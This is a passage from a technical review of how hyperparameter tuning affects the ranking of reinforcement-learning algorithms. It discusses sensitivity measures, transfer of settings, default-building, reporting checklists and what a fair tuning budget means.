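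Tuning may not explain the whole change, because the tuned runs also used different code. The team checked the code for one algorithm, CQL, because it came last on continuous control. They ran CQL's original code with its authors' tuning advice and several published configurations. It scored about as well as their own tuned version, so a faulty implementation is unlikely.

Tuning also improved the standing of behaviour cloning, which copies the actions in the data. It often ranked near the bottom of earlier leaderboards, but in JumpStart it ranked near the middle on continuous control. On Atari, a version that learns only from the better episodes came first with an interquartile mean of 0.99, followed by plain behaviour cloning with 0.95.

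#### When scores and rankings settle

Omi and colleagues then checked how quickly smaller searches reproduce the results of the full one. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten algorithms form 45 pairs, so two rankings that disagree on two pairs have a τ of (43 − 2)/45, or 0.91.

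On continuous control, most of the gain in score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of algorithms took longer to approach its final order. After 50 trials, a researcher would probably have had a good configuration of each algorithm without knowing reliably which algorithm was best. On Atari, by contrast, the ranking settled within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising throughout the search.

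The gaps between the algorithms probably explain the difference. On MuJoCo, the largest group of continuous tasks, seven of the ten algorithms had an interquartile mean between 1.017 and 1.035, where 1 matches the policy that produced the data. A small gain from further tuning is enough to reorder them. Atari had only five algorithms, and one of them, BCQ, scored 0.05 while the next lowest scored 0.84, a gap too large for any plausible amount of extra tuning to close.

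The team recommends 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise, but warns that rankings on continuous control can still change after that. They also argue against using the whole budget on repeated seeds, because that leaves most of the variation between configurations unexplored. Scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of pairs, and still did in 83% after the team removed outlying configurations.

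#### The same sweep can favour one algorithm

Giving each algorithm the same number of tuning trials may not treat them equally, because the hyperparameters that matter most can differ between algorithms. On Atari, the learning rate was the hyperparameter most closely associated with the score for every algorithm. On continuous control, this was true of only some algorithms, such as ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions. The most influential hyperparameter was γ for BCQ and network size for Decision Transformer, which treats an episode as a sequence to be completed.

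If a researcher sweeps ten learning rates for each algorithm and leaves everything else at its default, ACT gets most of the benefit it could get from tuning, while BCQ gets little. The researcher could still truthfully report the same number of trials for both.

Better defaults would reduce the damage when researchers can't run a search. Omi and colleagues pooled the best 10% of trials from each training environment and used the median value of each hyperparameter as a new default. They tested these defaults for six algorithms on 25 environments not used to choose them. The interquartile mean rose from 0.47 with the library's defaults to 0.70, while full tuning reached 0.93. A study that runs its baselines on library defaults could thus gain about half the benefit of tuning by switching to defaults like these, without new trials, provided someone has already done a large sweep.

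### Seven versions of SAC on fourteen tasks

JumpStart used recorded data, whereas *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, November 2026) tested rankings of agents that collect their own data. The paper examines SAC's critic, the network that estimates the value of each action. Standard SAC trains its critic on the next reward plus the critic's own estimate of the value of what follows, using single steps from a store of past experience.

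The six alternatives differ in three choices. The critic can predict advantages instead of action values. It can learn from several steps of reward, weighted by λ much as in PPO's advantage estimates, and it can learn these multi-step values from either fresh experience or stored segments. SAC-λ-R, which turned out to matter most, learns action values from multi-step returns on stored segments. SAC-λ does the same with fresh experience, and SAC-GAE-R learns advantages from stored segments.

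The team ran PPO and the seven versions of SAC on seven continuous-action tasks and seven discrete-action tasks. They ran PQN, a relative of DQN that needs no replay buffer, only on the discrete-action tasks. Each method got about 64 random configurations per task, with three or five seeds per configuration, for about 27,000 training runs in total. The team ranked the methods in several ways instead of tuning each one and reporting the winner.

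| Measure | Continuous actions | Discrete actions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of configurations that reach a given score | SAC-λ-R first, SAC-λ second | No version clearly above SAC |
| Peak, the best configuration for each task | SAC-λ-R first, SAC-GAE-R second | SAC, SAC-λ-R and both single-step advantage versions about level |
| Budget curve, one configuration for all tasks | SAC-λ-R first and SAC-λ second at every budget | SAC, the advantage versions and the versions with stored segments overlap |

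On continuous tasks, the same algorithm ranks first by every measure, but second place depends on the measure. A researcher with little compute would rank SAC-λ above SAC-GAE-R, while one who tunes for each task would rank SAC-GAE-R higher.

Results on single tasks are similarly mixed. By peak score, SAC-λ-R ranked first on five of the seven continuous tasks and four of the seven discrete ones, and never below fourth. By typical score, meaning the average over the middle half of configurations, it ranked first or second on every continuous task but seventh on MountainCar, a discrete task. Across the discrete tasks, PQN gained the most from extra tuning trials, so its rank depends more on the budget than the other methods' ranks do.

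The agreement between peak and typical scores strengthens the case for SAC-λ-R. A peak score is the maximum of 64 noisy averages, which favours noisier methods. The typical score involves no selection, so it avoids this bias.

Another reason to trust SAC-λ-R's lead over SAC is that the search region favoured SAC. Kleuker and colleagues placed it around a configuration they had tuned for SAC, and did not tune any of the new versions beforehand. They note that moving the region could change the ranking of the methods.

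The same design weakens other conclusions. On discrete tasks, the new versions only tied with SAC, and some of them might beat it in a hyperparameter region chosen for them. The configurations for PPO and PQN came from the same protocol, so their low rankings may partly reflect a region that suits SAC. PPO's ranking in this study is therefore much weaker evidence than the comparison between SAC-λ-R and SAC.

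The hyperparameter ranges also differed between versions. SAC's batch size ranged from 64 to 2,048, while the versions that learn from stored segments used between 1,024 and 4,096 and had their own update schedule. Kleuker and colleagues therefore credit the gain to the whole combination rather than to multi-step returns alone. In their data, the gain didn't depend on a high λ or long segments, since neither raised scores within the ranges they sampled.

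### Settings that fail in a new game or with more data

A ranking also depends on where the configurations came from, as Rainbow's loss to SiMPLe showed. To study how well good settings carry over, Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained DER and DrQ(ε), a variant of DQN, on 26 Atari games. Their designers had optimised both agents for 100,000 actions. The study varied hyperparameters such as the batch size, γ and the number of reward steps, and trained each agent for 100,000 actions and for 40 million frames (10 million actions). With five seeds per setting, this took about 108,000 runs.

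To summarise the results, they introduced the Tuning Hyperparameter Consistency (THC) score. Suppose a hyperparameter has *m* possible values. For each situation *s*, such as a game, they rank the values by performance and give averaged ranks to values whose results overlap. Then they measure how far the rank $R_s(x)$ of each value *x* moves between situations:

$$\mathrm{THC} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{x} \frac{\max_s R_s(x) - \min_s R_s(x)}{m - 1}$$

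A score of 0 means the ranking never changes. If three learning rates rank 1, 2 and 3 in one game and 3, 2 and 1 in another, their ranks change by 2, 0 and 2. Dividing each change by 2, the largest possible, and averaging gives 0.67, which suggests that the learning rate needs to be retuned for each game.

The best hyperparameter settings mostly agreed between the two agents, with every inconsistency score below 0.5. They mostly did not carry over from the small amount of data to the large one, and they varied most between games.

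These scores are hard to compare with each other because the formula uses the largest and smallest rank, and more situations make extreme ranks more likely. If five values were ranked at random and no results overlapped, the score would average 0.40 for two agents and almost 1 for 26 games. A score below 0.5 between two agents is therefore modest evidence of agreement, and the high score across games is partly due to the number of games.

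The results on individual games are more convincing. With 40 million frames, a batch size of 4 was the best for DrQ(ε) on Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Seaquest, and the worst on almost every other game. On Gopher, learning from 1 step of reward instead of DER's usual 10 multiplied the return by about 28, and lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 multiplied it by 4.5.

The amount of data could also reverse the ranking of hyperparameter values. With 100,000 actions, the best number of reward steps was around 10, but with 40 million frames it was much lower, down to 1 for DER. Making the convolutional layers a quarter of their usual width gave the worst result with little data and the best with a lot. With little data, layer normalisation in the final layers was worse than no normalisation, but with a lot of data it was the best kind of normalisation.

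These results matter for any benchmark that reuses settings. If a researcher compares a new method with DER at 40 million frames and keeps DER's published settings, DER runs with settings chosen for a hundredth as much data. The ranking would favour the new method even if both used the same code and number of seeds. Obando-Ceron and colleagues say that researchers commonly tune on three to five games before testing on the full set. This carries a similar risk, because it helps whichever algorithm needs similar settings on the tuning games and the rest.

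### Which rankings hold up

A ranking is robust to tuning when the gap between two algorithms is larger than what the lower-ranked one could gain from a better configuration. BCQ's last place on the Atari data meets this condition after roughly 200 trials per game. SAC-λ-R's lead over SAC on continuous tasks also meets it, because the lead appears at every budget and in a search region that favours SAC. But that lead covers only seven tasks, and the two algorithms differ in more than their critics.

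Tuning can easily change the ranking of algorithms with similar scores. PPO's small lead over TRPO on HalfCheetah disappeared with a different network, and IQL and BCQ swapped places when a proper search replaced the published settings. Ranking the seven algorithms that finished within 0.02 of each other on MuJoCo means little even after 200 trials, and it would be safer to say they perform about equally.

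Even when every algorithm is tuned well, their ranking still depends on the choice of tasks. Omi and colleagues drew random groups of 12 from their 57 continuous data sets, and in 24% of the groups an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both measures. This happened in 15% of groups of 20 and about 10% of groups of 25. By choosing the data sets deliberately, they could put ACT, Decision Transformer or BCQ first with only 10 to 12 data sets, about as many as well-known papers use.

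The strongest evidence for a ranking is therefore a pair of curves, plotting performance against tuning budget, that do not cross when measured on many tasks and with the amount of data the claim covers. Most published comparisons of PPO with a newer method provide a single point on each curve, often at different budgets. These points show that one configuration beat another, but not which algorithm would win after the same search.

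## Measuring how much an algorithm depends on tuning

Since tuning can change which algorithm wins, some researchers propose measuring how much each algorithm depends on it and reporting that measurement next to the score. Two algorithms may reach the same average return after a sweep on every task, even though one uses the same configuration throughout and the other needs a new one each time. A table of tuned scores shows them as equal, but the second would take much more work to use on a new task.

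### Hyperparameter sensitivity

Adkins and colleagues calculate hyperparameter sensitivity from two scores that come out of the same sweep. The per-environment tuned score is the average of the best scores in each environment. The cross-environment tuned score is the highest average that any single configuration reaches. Sensitivity is the difference:

$$\Phi(\omega) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \max_{h} \Gamma(\omega, e, h) \; - \; \max_{h} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \Gamma(\omega, e, h)$$

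Here ω is the algorithm, $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of environments, and $\Gamma(\omega, e, h)$ is the normalised score of configuration *h* in environment *e*. Suppose a sweep tries three configurations in two environments:

| Configuration | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.575 |

Tuning separately for each environment selects A in the first and C in the second, for an average of 0.925. The best single configuration is B, which averages 0.70, so the sensitivity is the difference, 0.225. The sensitivity would be zero if one configuration were best in both environments, and it can never be negative.

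The scores need a common scale before anyone can average them. In the sweep by Adkins and colleagues, PPO's average return over training reached about 2,300 on HalfCheetah and 33 on Swimmer, so without rescaling the best configuration for HalfCheetah would win almost regardless of how it did on Swimmer. They pool the scores of all algorithms and configurations in an environment, find the 5th and 95th percentiles, and compute

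$$\Gamma = \frac{G - G_5}{G_{95} - G_5}$$

where *G* is the configuration's average return over training and over seeds, and $G_5$ and $G_{95}$ are the two percentiles for that environment.

The difference can make a weak algorithm look less dependent on tuning than it is. An algorithm that scores 0.30 when tuned and 0.15 with a single configuration has a sensitivity of 0.15, less than the 0.225 in the example, yet it loses half its score. Kleuker and colleagues therefore divide the sensitivity by the tuned score, which gives 50% for the weak algorithm and 24% for the example. On their seven continuous-action tasks, PPO lost 38% of its tuned score, SAC lost 17.5%, and SAC-λ-R, the version that learns from stored multi-step segments, lost 14%. PPO's loss may be smaller in a search region chosen for PPO instead of SAC.

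### What normalisation did to PPO

Because rewards differ greatly in size between environments, many people believe that rescaling the quantities that enter PPO's update lets one learning rate or entropy coefficient work in more of them. Adkins and colleagues used the measure to test this belief for six kinds of rescaling. Some are standard in PPO code, and others come from DreamerV3, whose designers introduced them partly to reduce the need for tuning.

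Two of the six use the symlog function, $\mathrm{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$, which compresses large numbers, turning 10 into 2.4 and 1,000 into 6.9. The table gives each change's effect relative to PPO without normalisation.

| Change to PPO | What it does | Tuned score | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-minibatch advantage normalisation | Subtracts the minibatch's mean advantage and divides by its standard deviation | Higher | Higher, by less than the score |
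| Advantage percentile scaling | Divides advantages by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of estimated returns | Higher | Higher, by more than the score |
| Percentile scaling with a lower bound | Does the same, but keeps the divisor above a threshold | Higher | Higher, by more than the score |
| Symlog of value targets | Compresses the numbers the value network learns to predict | Lower | Perhaps slightly higher |
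| Observation normalisation | Subtracts a running mean and divides by a running standard deviation | Little change | Perhaps slightly lower |
| Symlog of observations | Compresses the network's inputs | Little change | Little change |

No change both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. All three ways of rescaling advantages raised both. The cross-environment score, which is the score of the best single configuration, equals the tuned score minus the sensitivity, so it improves when the tuned score rises by more than the sensitivity. This happened with per-minibatch normalisation, but percentile scaling lowered the cross-environment score. Researchers who tune for each environment would report percentile scaling as an improvement, while someone who wants one configuration for all five robots would do better with plain PPO.

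The experiment covered Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d in Brax. When Adkins and colleagues left out each robot in turn, the changes mostly kept their positions relative to plain PPO. Percentile scaling may still help in DreamerV3 itself, which trains very differently, or on a wider range of tasks. The team also suggests that rewards on the five robots may not vary enough in size to show the benefit of symlog.

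The grid weakens the result somewhat. It had five values each for the policy's learning rate, the value network's learning rate, the entropy coefficient and λ, and λ stopped at 0.9, below the usual 0.95. Adkins and colleagues list one configuration of plain PPO for each robot, apparently the best, and Hopper's has the grid's highest λ and its lowest entropy coefficient and policy learning rate. A wider grid might have given Hopper a higher score and changed the measured sensitivity. Adkins and colleagues also dropped configurations that diverged in more than 10% of runs and averaged the rest over the runs that did not diverge, so the measure leaves out some of the risk of diverging.

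### How many hyperparameters need separate tuning

Two algorithms can be equally sensitive to their hyperparameters even if one needs only a new learning rate in each environment and the other needs new settings for a dozen interacting hyperparameters. Adkins and colleagues distinguish these cases by effective hyperparameter dimensionality, the smallest number of hyperparameters that a researcher must tune per environment to get nearly the full benefit of tuning.

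The calculation starts from the best single configuration. A chosen subset *S* of the hyperparameters may then change between environments, while the rest keep their values. If *P(S)* is the best average score under this rule, the effective dimensionality is

$$d(\omega) = \min |S| \quad \text{such that} \quad P(S) \geq 0.95 \cdot P(\text{all})$$

*P* is the cross-environment score when the subset is empty and the per-environment score when it contains all the hyperparameters. Suppose an algorithm has four hyperparameters and the scores from the earlier example, so the threshold is 0.95 × 0.925, or 0.879. If tuning λ alone gives 0.82 and tuning it with the entropy coefficient gives 0.89, the effective dimensionality is two. A full grid already contains every combination, so the calculation needs no new training runs, and four hyperparameters have only 16 subsets to check.

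For plain PPO, the most useful single hyperparameter to tune per robot was λ, followed by the entropy coefficient. With either kind of percentile scaling, it was the value network's learning rate, and with symlog value targets, it was the policy's learning rate. A researcher who adds one of these changes to PPO but keeps tuning the same hyperparameter may therefore miss much of the gain.

Percentile scaling without a lower bound also increased the number of hyperparameters needed to reach the 95% threshold. The versions with and without a lower bound had similar effects on score and sensitivity, but the one with a lower bound did better when only a few hyperparameters could vary. For some PPO variants the score levelled off after three tuned hyperparameters, and for others it kept rising almost linearly up to four. The ranking of plain PPO and percentile scaling depended on how many hyperparameters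 the researcher tuned, so a fair comparison has to state that number.

### The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark

Measuring sensitivity takes an accurate score for the best configuration in every environment. Patterson and colleagues avoid this by comparing algorithms only on their best single configuration. Their benchmark has four steps:

1. Run every configuration in every environment a few times, for example with three seeds.
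2. Convert each score to a common scale.
3. For each algorithm, choose the configuration with the highest average score across the environments.
4. Run that configuration many more times in every environment, for example with 100 seeds, and report those scores.

In step 2, they pool the results of all algorithms and configurations in an environment and replace each score with the fraction of the pool that scored lower. A value of 0.25 means a quarter of the results were worse.

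Patterson and colleagues applied the benchmark to the four algorithms and six small environments of their wrong-ranking study. One of the algorithms, DeepQ, is a version of DQN that trains on the squared error. It looked reliable when tuned separately for each environment, but with a single configuration for all six it did worse than random actions in Cliff World and Lunar Lander, because the configuration with the best average performed poorly in those two. The four algorithms ranked in the same order either way, so the ranking alone would not have revealed the failure.

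The benchmark is also less noisy. In 10,000 simulated papers with three tuning seeds, it always ranked the four algorithms correctly, whereas separate tuning often got the order wrong even with far more seeds. Averaging over six environments cancels much of the luck in choosing a configuration. However, the benchmark had an easier task, since it had to get only one overall order right rather than one for each environment. Its rankings within single environments were also less stable than its overall ranking.

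In a larger test, Patterson and colleagues examined whether the type of noise matters in DDPG, which explores by adding random noise to its actions. The original version used Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, in which each random push resembles the previous one. Later versions used independent Gaussian noise, and their designers said the change made no difference but had not tested this carefully. Patterson and colleagues tried 36 configurations of each version on the 28 simulated-robot tasks of the DeepMind Control suite, with three seeds per task. They then trained the configuration chosen for each version with 30 seeds per task, or 840 runs per version.

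The average scores did not differ meaningfully. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise did better on 10 of the 28 tasks, but the gain was large only on a task where a two-legged robot runs. That gain could come from the noise or from using one compromise configuration for every task. The sweep included only two noise strengths, few for a study of noise. Still, the result is good evidence that switching the kind of noise won't help someone who keeps one configuration for the whole suite.

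### Scoring randomly drawn configurations

Both approaches still reward an algorithm for its best configuration, however rare good ones are. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, score an algorithm without searching for a good configuration. They want to know which algorithms work across many environments with little or no tuning, so they require each algorithm's definition to be complete, meaning that the user supplies only basic facts about the environment, such as the number of actions. A designer can make an existing algorithm complete by specifying a distribution for its hyperparameters. Each run then draws a new configuration and a new seed, and the score is the average over runs.

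In the three-configuration example, the average over random draws is 0.625, the best single configuration scores 0.70, and separate tuning scores 0.925. Adding a fourth configuration that scores zero everywhere would lower the random average to 0.47 and leave the other two figures unchanged. The random average depends heavily on the distribution from which configurations are drawn, and a designer who knows the algorithm well can narrow that distribution. Jordan and colleagues see this as an advantage, because other users need to know which distribution works well.

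They object to the usual practice of tuning first and reporting afterwards because the final score ignores the experience used for tuning. For example, they imagine an algorithm that treats all its policy weights as hyperparameters. Once the tuner had found the best policy, the algorithm would look perfect without having learned anything. Their method allows an algorithm to tune itself, provided the tuning uses the same limited training time and starts afresh in every trial.

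Jordan and colleagues also guard against benchmarks that contain many versions of one easy task. They weight the environments by solving a game in which one player picks an algorithm to get a high score, and an opponent picks an environment and a reference algorithm to keep that score low. Duplicating a task on which an algorithm does well then doesn't raise that algorithm's overall score.

Adkins and colleagues object that random draws do not reflect how people tune, since few researchers would keep a configuration that collapsed in its first run. The average score over random draws also varies with both the configurations and the seeds, so estimating it precisely takes many runs. It best predicts how an algorithm will do when somebody can do only one run and has no good default. If one exists, its score is more relevant.

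### Algorithms that come with one configuration

Some designers present their algorithms as needing no tuning. The best-known example is DreamerV3, whose designers used a single configuration on tasks ranging from Atari to Minecraft. This saves users a hyperparameter sweep, but the designers still had to find that configuration and may have tuned the algorithm to do so.

Adkins and colleagues count 26 hyperparameters in the first version of Dreamer, 28 in the second and 41 in the third, DreamerV3. Three of the new ones belong to percentile scaling: the percentiles, the lower bound and the rate at which old estimates fade. Users don't have to set values that are fixed in the code, but someone still had to choose them. We can't tell from these counts how many configurations the designers tried before settling on DreamerV3's.

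Some newer projects disclose more. PufferAI reports the tens of thousands of experiments behind its library's defaults, and Osman and colleagues published the specifications of their CPPO sweeps. If such an algorithm beats PPO at library defaults, only the winner has been tuned through a large search across environments. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark has the same weakness, since repeated tuning on its environments favours laboratories with more compute.

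A stricter test scores a configuration on tasks that were not used to choose it. For each task, Kleuker and colleagues select the configuration that does best on all the other tasks and record its score on the one left out. In the two-environment example, A is best in the first environment and scores 0.30 in the second, while C is best in the second and scores 0.20 in the first. The transfer score is the average, 0.25, far below the 0.70 that B achieves when the configuration is chosen using both environments.

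The same gap appears in their experiments. When the best single configuration was chosen using every continuous-action task, PPO kept 62% of the tuned score and SAC-λ-R kept 86%. On tasks left out of that choice, PPO kept less than half and SAC-λ-R about 75%. A configuration that works on a whole benchmark can therefore do noticeably worse on the next task, even a similar one.

Tuning on a small part of a benchmark is riskier still. Patterson and colleagues simulated tuning on two of the six small environments with three seeds and then reporting results on all six. Only about 40% of these simulated studies ranked the four algorithms correctly. The simulation cannot show how often the similar practice of tuning on a few Atari games goes wrong, but it suggests that a few environments are a poor guide to the rest when the algorithms are sensitive to their hyperparameters.

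The difficulty also exists outside reinforcement learning. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) analyses results from AlgoPerf, a competition for neural network training methods. In its self-tuning category, one configuration must work on nine training problems. The learning rate was consistently among the two most important hyperparameters, and the ranges that worked best on each problem were hard to reconcile.

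### Building better defaults from a large sweep

Researchers can also build a single configuration from the results of past sweeps. Omi and colleagues built the JumpStart defaults by taking the median of each hyperparameter across the best trials. They took the median of the logarithms for hyperparameters on a logarithmic scale, and the most common choice for options without an order. These defaults recovered about half the gain from full tuning.

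Omi and colleagues made five groups of five environments and built the new defaults tested on each group without using that group's data. On average, scores fell short of the score of the policy that produced the data by 0.55 with the library's defaults, 0.41 with the new defaults, and 0.27 with full tuning.

To see why the defaults carried over, the team looked at the best 25% of trials in each left-out environment. For each hyperparameter, they found the smallest region containing 80% of the values in those trials and checked whether the default fell inside it. The new defaults fell inside 61–83% of the time, depending on the algorithm, compared with 33–63% for the library's defaults and 52–63% for values drawn at random from the search space. Judged one hyperparameter at a time, the library's defaults were therefore often no better than random values.

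Good values thus tend to lie in broad regions that environments share. But the remaining half of the gain requires tuning for each environment, partly because the most influential hyperparameters change between environments. Most of the algorithms depended mainly on one to three hyperparameters at a time. For ACT, the learning rate mattered most overall, but the length of its action sequences mattered most on several robot and maze tasks.

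Taking each median separately can also produce a poor combination. If high learning rates work only with large batches and low ones only with small batches, the medians may pair a learning rate with a batch size that nobody found to work. The defaults in JumpStart still worked well. The same method may recover less of the gain for PPO agents because they collect their own data. Testing this would require a large public sweep of PPO.

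### What can change the measured sensitivity

Every measure of sensitivity depends on which environments it covers. Adding two easy environments, where every configuration scores 1, to the three-configuration example would cut the sensitivity from 0.225 to 0.1125 without changing the algorithm. Adkins and colleagues note that normalisation partly counteracts this because it stretches small differences between scores. But if those differences are mostly noise, normalisation stretches the noise.

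Leaving out a difficult environment has a similar effect. Patterson and colleagues found that DQN looks easy to tune on Acrobot, Cartpole and Mountain Car, three tasks that researchers often use together. Puddle World is also easy to tune alone, but few learning rates work well in both Puddle World and Cartpole, so DQN becomes highly sensitive once the benchmark includes Puddle World.

The choice of grid can raise or lower the measured sensitivity. If the example's sweep included a specialist configuration with scores of 1.0 and 0.1, the sensitivity would rise to 0.275. If it instead included a good all-rounder with scores of 0.8 and 0.85, the sensitivity would drop to 0.10. A coarse grid or a small number of random draws is less likely to include an all-rounder, so a small sweep may make an algorithm look more sensitive than it is.

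An algorithm's sensitivity also depends on the other algorithms in the comparison, because they help set the scale. If a new algorithm does so well in environment 1 that the top of the scale doubles, the scores of A, B and C there fall by half and the sensitivity drops from 0.225 to 0.175, although nobody has retrained an agent. Sensitivities from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same normalisation.

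Noise also inflates the measure. The per-environment score adds up the luck of a separate winner in each environment, while the cross-environment score averages over environments before picking one. Suppose 100 configurations are equally good in all of *M* environments, and single runs have a standard deviation of σ. With *k* seeds each, the apparent sensitivity is about

$$2.51 \cdot \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}} \left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\right)$$

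If scores have a standard deviation of σ = 0.1 across seeds and there are five environments, the measured sensitivity is 0.08 with three seeds and 0.01 with 200 seeds, although the true value is zero. Adkins and colleagues used 200 seeds per configuration, so their comparison is much more reliable than that of Kleuker and colleagues, who used three or five. Some of the sensitivity Kleuker and colleagues measured is probably noise, which makes algorithms with more variable runs look more sensitive than they are.

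Low sensitivity matters less to users who will tune anyway, such as a company training one controller for one robot. The tuned score predicts that company's result better than the cross-environment score, so percentile scaling may be worth adding to PPO even though it makes tuning more necessary. The comparison should then include the compute used for tuning, because a sensitive algorithm may need many more trials to reach its peak.

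Some researchers choose a rule between the two extremes. *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (2026) compares methods on OGBench, a benchmark with five tasks in each domain, and argues that most methods need tuning for each domain. It selects one configuration per method for each domain, using two of the domain's tasks with four seeds each, and gives all methods a similar number of tuning runs. The final scores come from 12 new seeds on all five tasks. Because three of the tasks were not used for tuning, the results also show whether the tuned values carry over to closely related tasks.

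## Rules for a comparison that others can trust and repeat

Whether researchers choose one configuration per environment, per domain or for a whole benchmark, readers can check the result only if the paper records how the search went. Eimer and colleagues propose a recipe of seven steps for every method in a comparison, including the baselines:

1. Separate the training conditions from the test conditions. These cover variations of the environment and the seeds of the environment, the agent and the tuner.
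2. Define a search space with every hyperparameter that is likely to matter.
3. Choose a tuner.
4. Set its budget, or a rule for when it stops.
5. Choose the score, measured over enough episodes to be reliable.
6. Run the tuner on the training conditions with several tuning seeds.
7. Train the incumbents on separate test seeds and report those results.

Authors who reuse a published configuration should state where it came from and how its creators tuned it. The tuning budget and search space should match those used for the other methods. If the budget or search space is unknown, Eimer and colleagues prefer a new search. By this standard, the comparison of GPPO with PPO should have included a new search for PPO instead of using the Zoo's values.

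### What to write down

The same paper has a checklist of 17 items for authors to fill in. The table groups the main ones.

| Record | What the authors state | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | Each hyperparameter, its range and its scale | See which values the search could not find |
| Tuner | The software, its method and its settings | Run the same search |
| Budget | Trials, timesteps or hours for each method | Judge whether a baseline got too little tuning |
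| Score | The quantity the tuner optimised | Spot a search that favoured fast early learning |
| Tuning seeds | How many, and which | Repeat the selection |
| Test seeds | How many, and which | Check that the two sets don't overlap |
| Final values | The chosen configuration for each method and environment | Rerun the winner without the search |
| Code and machines | Training and tuning code, package versions, hardware | Look for causes when a rerun gives a different score |

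Publishing the search space can help readers find problems that a list of final values would hide. Eimer and colleagues print an example search space for PPO that samples λ between 0.8 and 0.9. A reader who knows PPO can see that a tuner using it could never try the common value of 0.95.

The checklist has no entry for the tuner's own seed, although the recipe includes it. It also omits the runs that authors made while developing their method, before the official search began.

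### What authors report, and what conferences require

Varoquaux's *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* describes how authors at two leading conferences ran their experiments. About 36% of the NeurIPS authors and 49% of the ICLR authors replied. Most respondents who ran experiments had tuned their hyperparameters, almost half of them by hand and most of the rest by grid search. They typically varied three to five hyperparameters in fewer than 50 training runs, and reported about four results per model and task.

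Most also tuned their baselines, but the summary doesn't show how much tuning effort went into each side. The survey is several years old and covers all of machine learning, so it is only a rough guide to reinforcement learning today.

Conferences now require some of this information. NeurIPS (2026) rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist, in which authors state whether the paper gives the hyperparameters and how they were chosen, whether it has suitable error bars, and how much compute each experiment took. Under the guidelines, authors should also disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example in preliminary or failed runs. This disclosure would reveal some of the uncounted tuning. However, authors may answer "No" if they give a reason, and NeurIPS accepts heavy compute use as a reason for leaving out error bars.

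The 2025 and 2026 checklists for IJCAI, an international AI conference, include a more precise question about tuning. Authors state whether the paper gives the number and range of values they tried for each hyperparameter during its development, and how they selected the final ones. This covers both hand tuning and automatic searches. Neither this question nor the NeurIPS ones cover whether the baselines got the same tuning budget, or whether the test seeds differed from the tuning seeds. A paper could therefore meet both checklists' requirements and still compare a heavily tuned method with a baseline at its default settings.

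### What "equal tuning" can mean

Feurer and Hutter (2019) argue that a comparison is fair only if every method gets the same level of tuning for the problem at hand. That level could be measured in trials, timesteps, or GPU hours, and the choice of measure can change which method performs best.

In this invented example, a researcher compares PPO, a PPO variant and SAC by random search. In each method's search space, 5% of configurations are good and the rest score 0.40. A good configuration scores 0.85 for PPO, 0.90 for the variant and 0.80 for SAC. A trial uses 10 million timesteps for PPO and the variant, and 1 million for SAC. A trial takes 10 minutes for PPO, 20 minutes for the variant and an hour for SAC. The table shows how many trials each method gets and the expected score of its best trial.

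| Budget per method | PPO | PPO variant | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trials | 20 trials, 0.69 | 20 trials, **0.72** | 20 trials, 0.66 |
| 100 million timesteps | 10 trials, 0.58 | 10 trials, 0.60 | 100 trials, **0.80** |
| 10 hours on one graphics card | 60 trials, **0.83** | 30 trials, 0.79 | 10 trials, 0.56 |

The best method depends on whether the budget is counted in timesteps, hours or trials. On a real robot, timesteps are scarce, so SAC is the best choice. With a fast simulator, hours matter more, and PPO is the better choice. Counting trials makes most sense when one run of each method takes about the same amount of compute.

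Elapsed time also depends on the number of machines, and random search makes better use of many machines than a model-based tuner. A budget in hours is therefore fair only if the tuners run on comparable hardware, as Eimer and colleagues point out.

Giving each algorithm the same number of trials can also result in unequal compute if the tuner stops weak runs early. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), which compares algorithms that learn to attack simulated computer networks, gave every algorithm 250 trials of up to 5 million timesteps. The tuner could stop a trial as early as its second evaluation, at 2 million timesteps. An algorithm's search could therefore use between 0.5 and 1.25 billion timesteps, depending on how many trials the tuner stopped early.

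#### When one method has more hyperparameters

Patterson and colleagues ask that, at a minimum, every method get the same number of configurations. If one algorithm has a single hyperparameter and gets six values, an algorithm with two should get three values for one and two for the other, which also makes six configurations. Giving both algorithms six values per hyperparameter would give the second one 36 configurations.

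Giving each method the same number of trials puts the more complex method at a disadvantage. Suppose 5% of PPO's search space is good, and a variant adds two hyperparameters that each have to fall in the correct half of their range. Only 1.25% of the variant's space is then good. With 20 random trials, PPO has a 64% chance of finding a good configuration and the variant has a 22% chance. The variant would need 82 trials to reach 64%.

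Some recent papers accept this handicap for their own methods. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), which tests ways of learning with help from an existing controller, gave each method 30 trials, although its own method, EDGE, had two more hyperparameters than the SAC search space on which it based the others. Kleuker and colleagues also kept the number of configurations equal, and note that this disadvantages their SAC variants with extra hyperparameters.

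Giving each method the same tuning budget seems the right default for a paper that proposes a more complex method. Anyone who adopts the method will also have to tune its extra hyperparameters, so the comparison should account for that work. A larger budget for the complex method makes sense if the question is how well it could perform after thorough tuning.

If the log gives the timesteps and training time of every random-search trial, readers can use the same runs to plot the expected best score against trials, experience or hours. Researchers therefore don't have to settle on one definition of the tuning budget before they start.

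### Three purposes for tuning

Patterson and colleagues argue that the right procedure depends on the purpose of the experiment. They distinguish three:

- **Understanding an algorithm.** The researcher reports the whole sensitivity curve and doesn't need to pick a winner.
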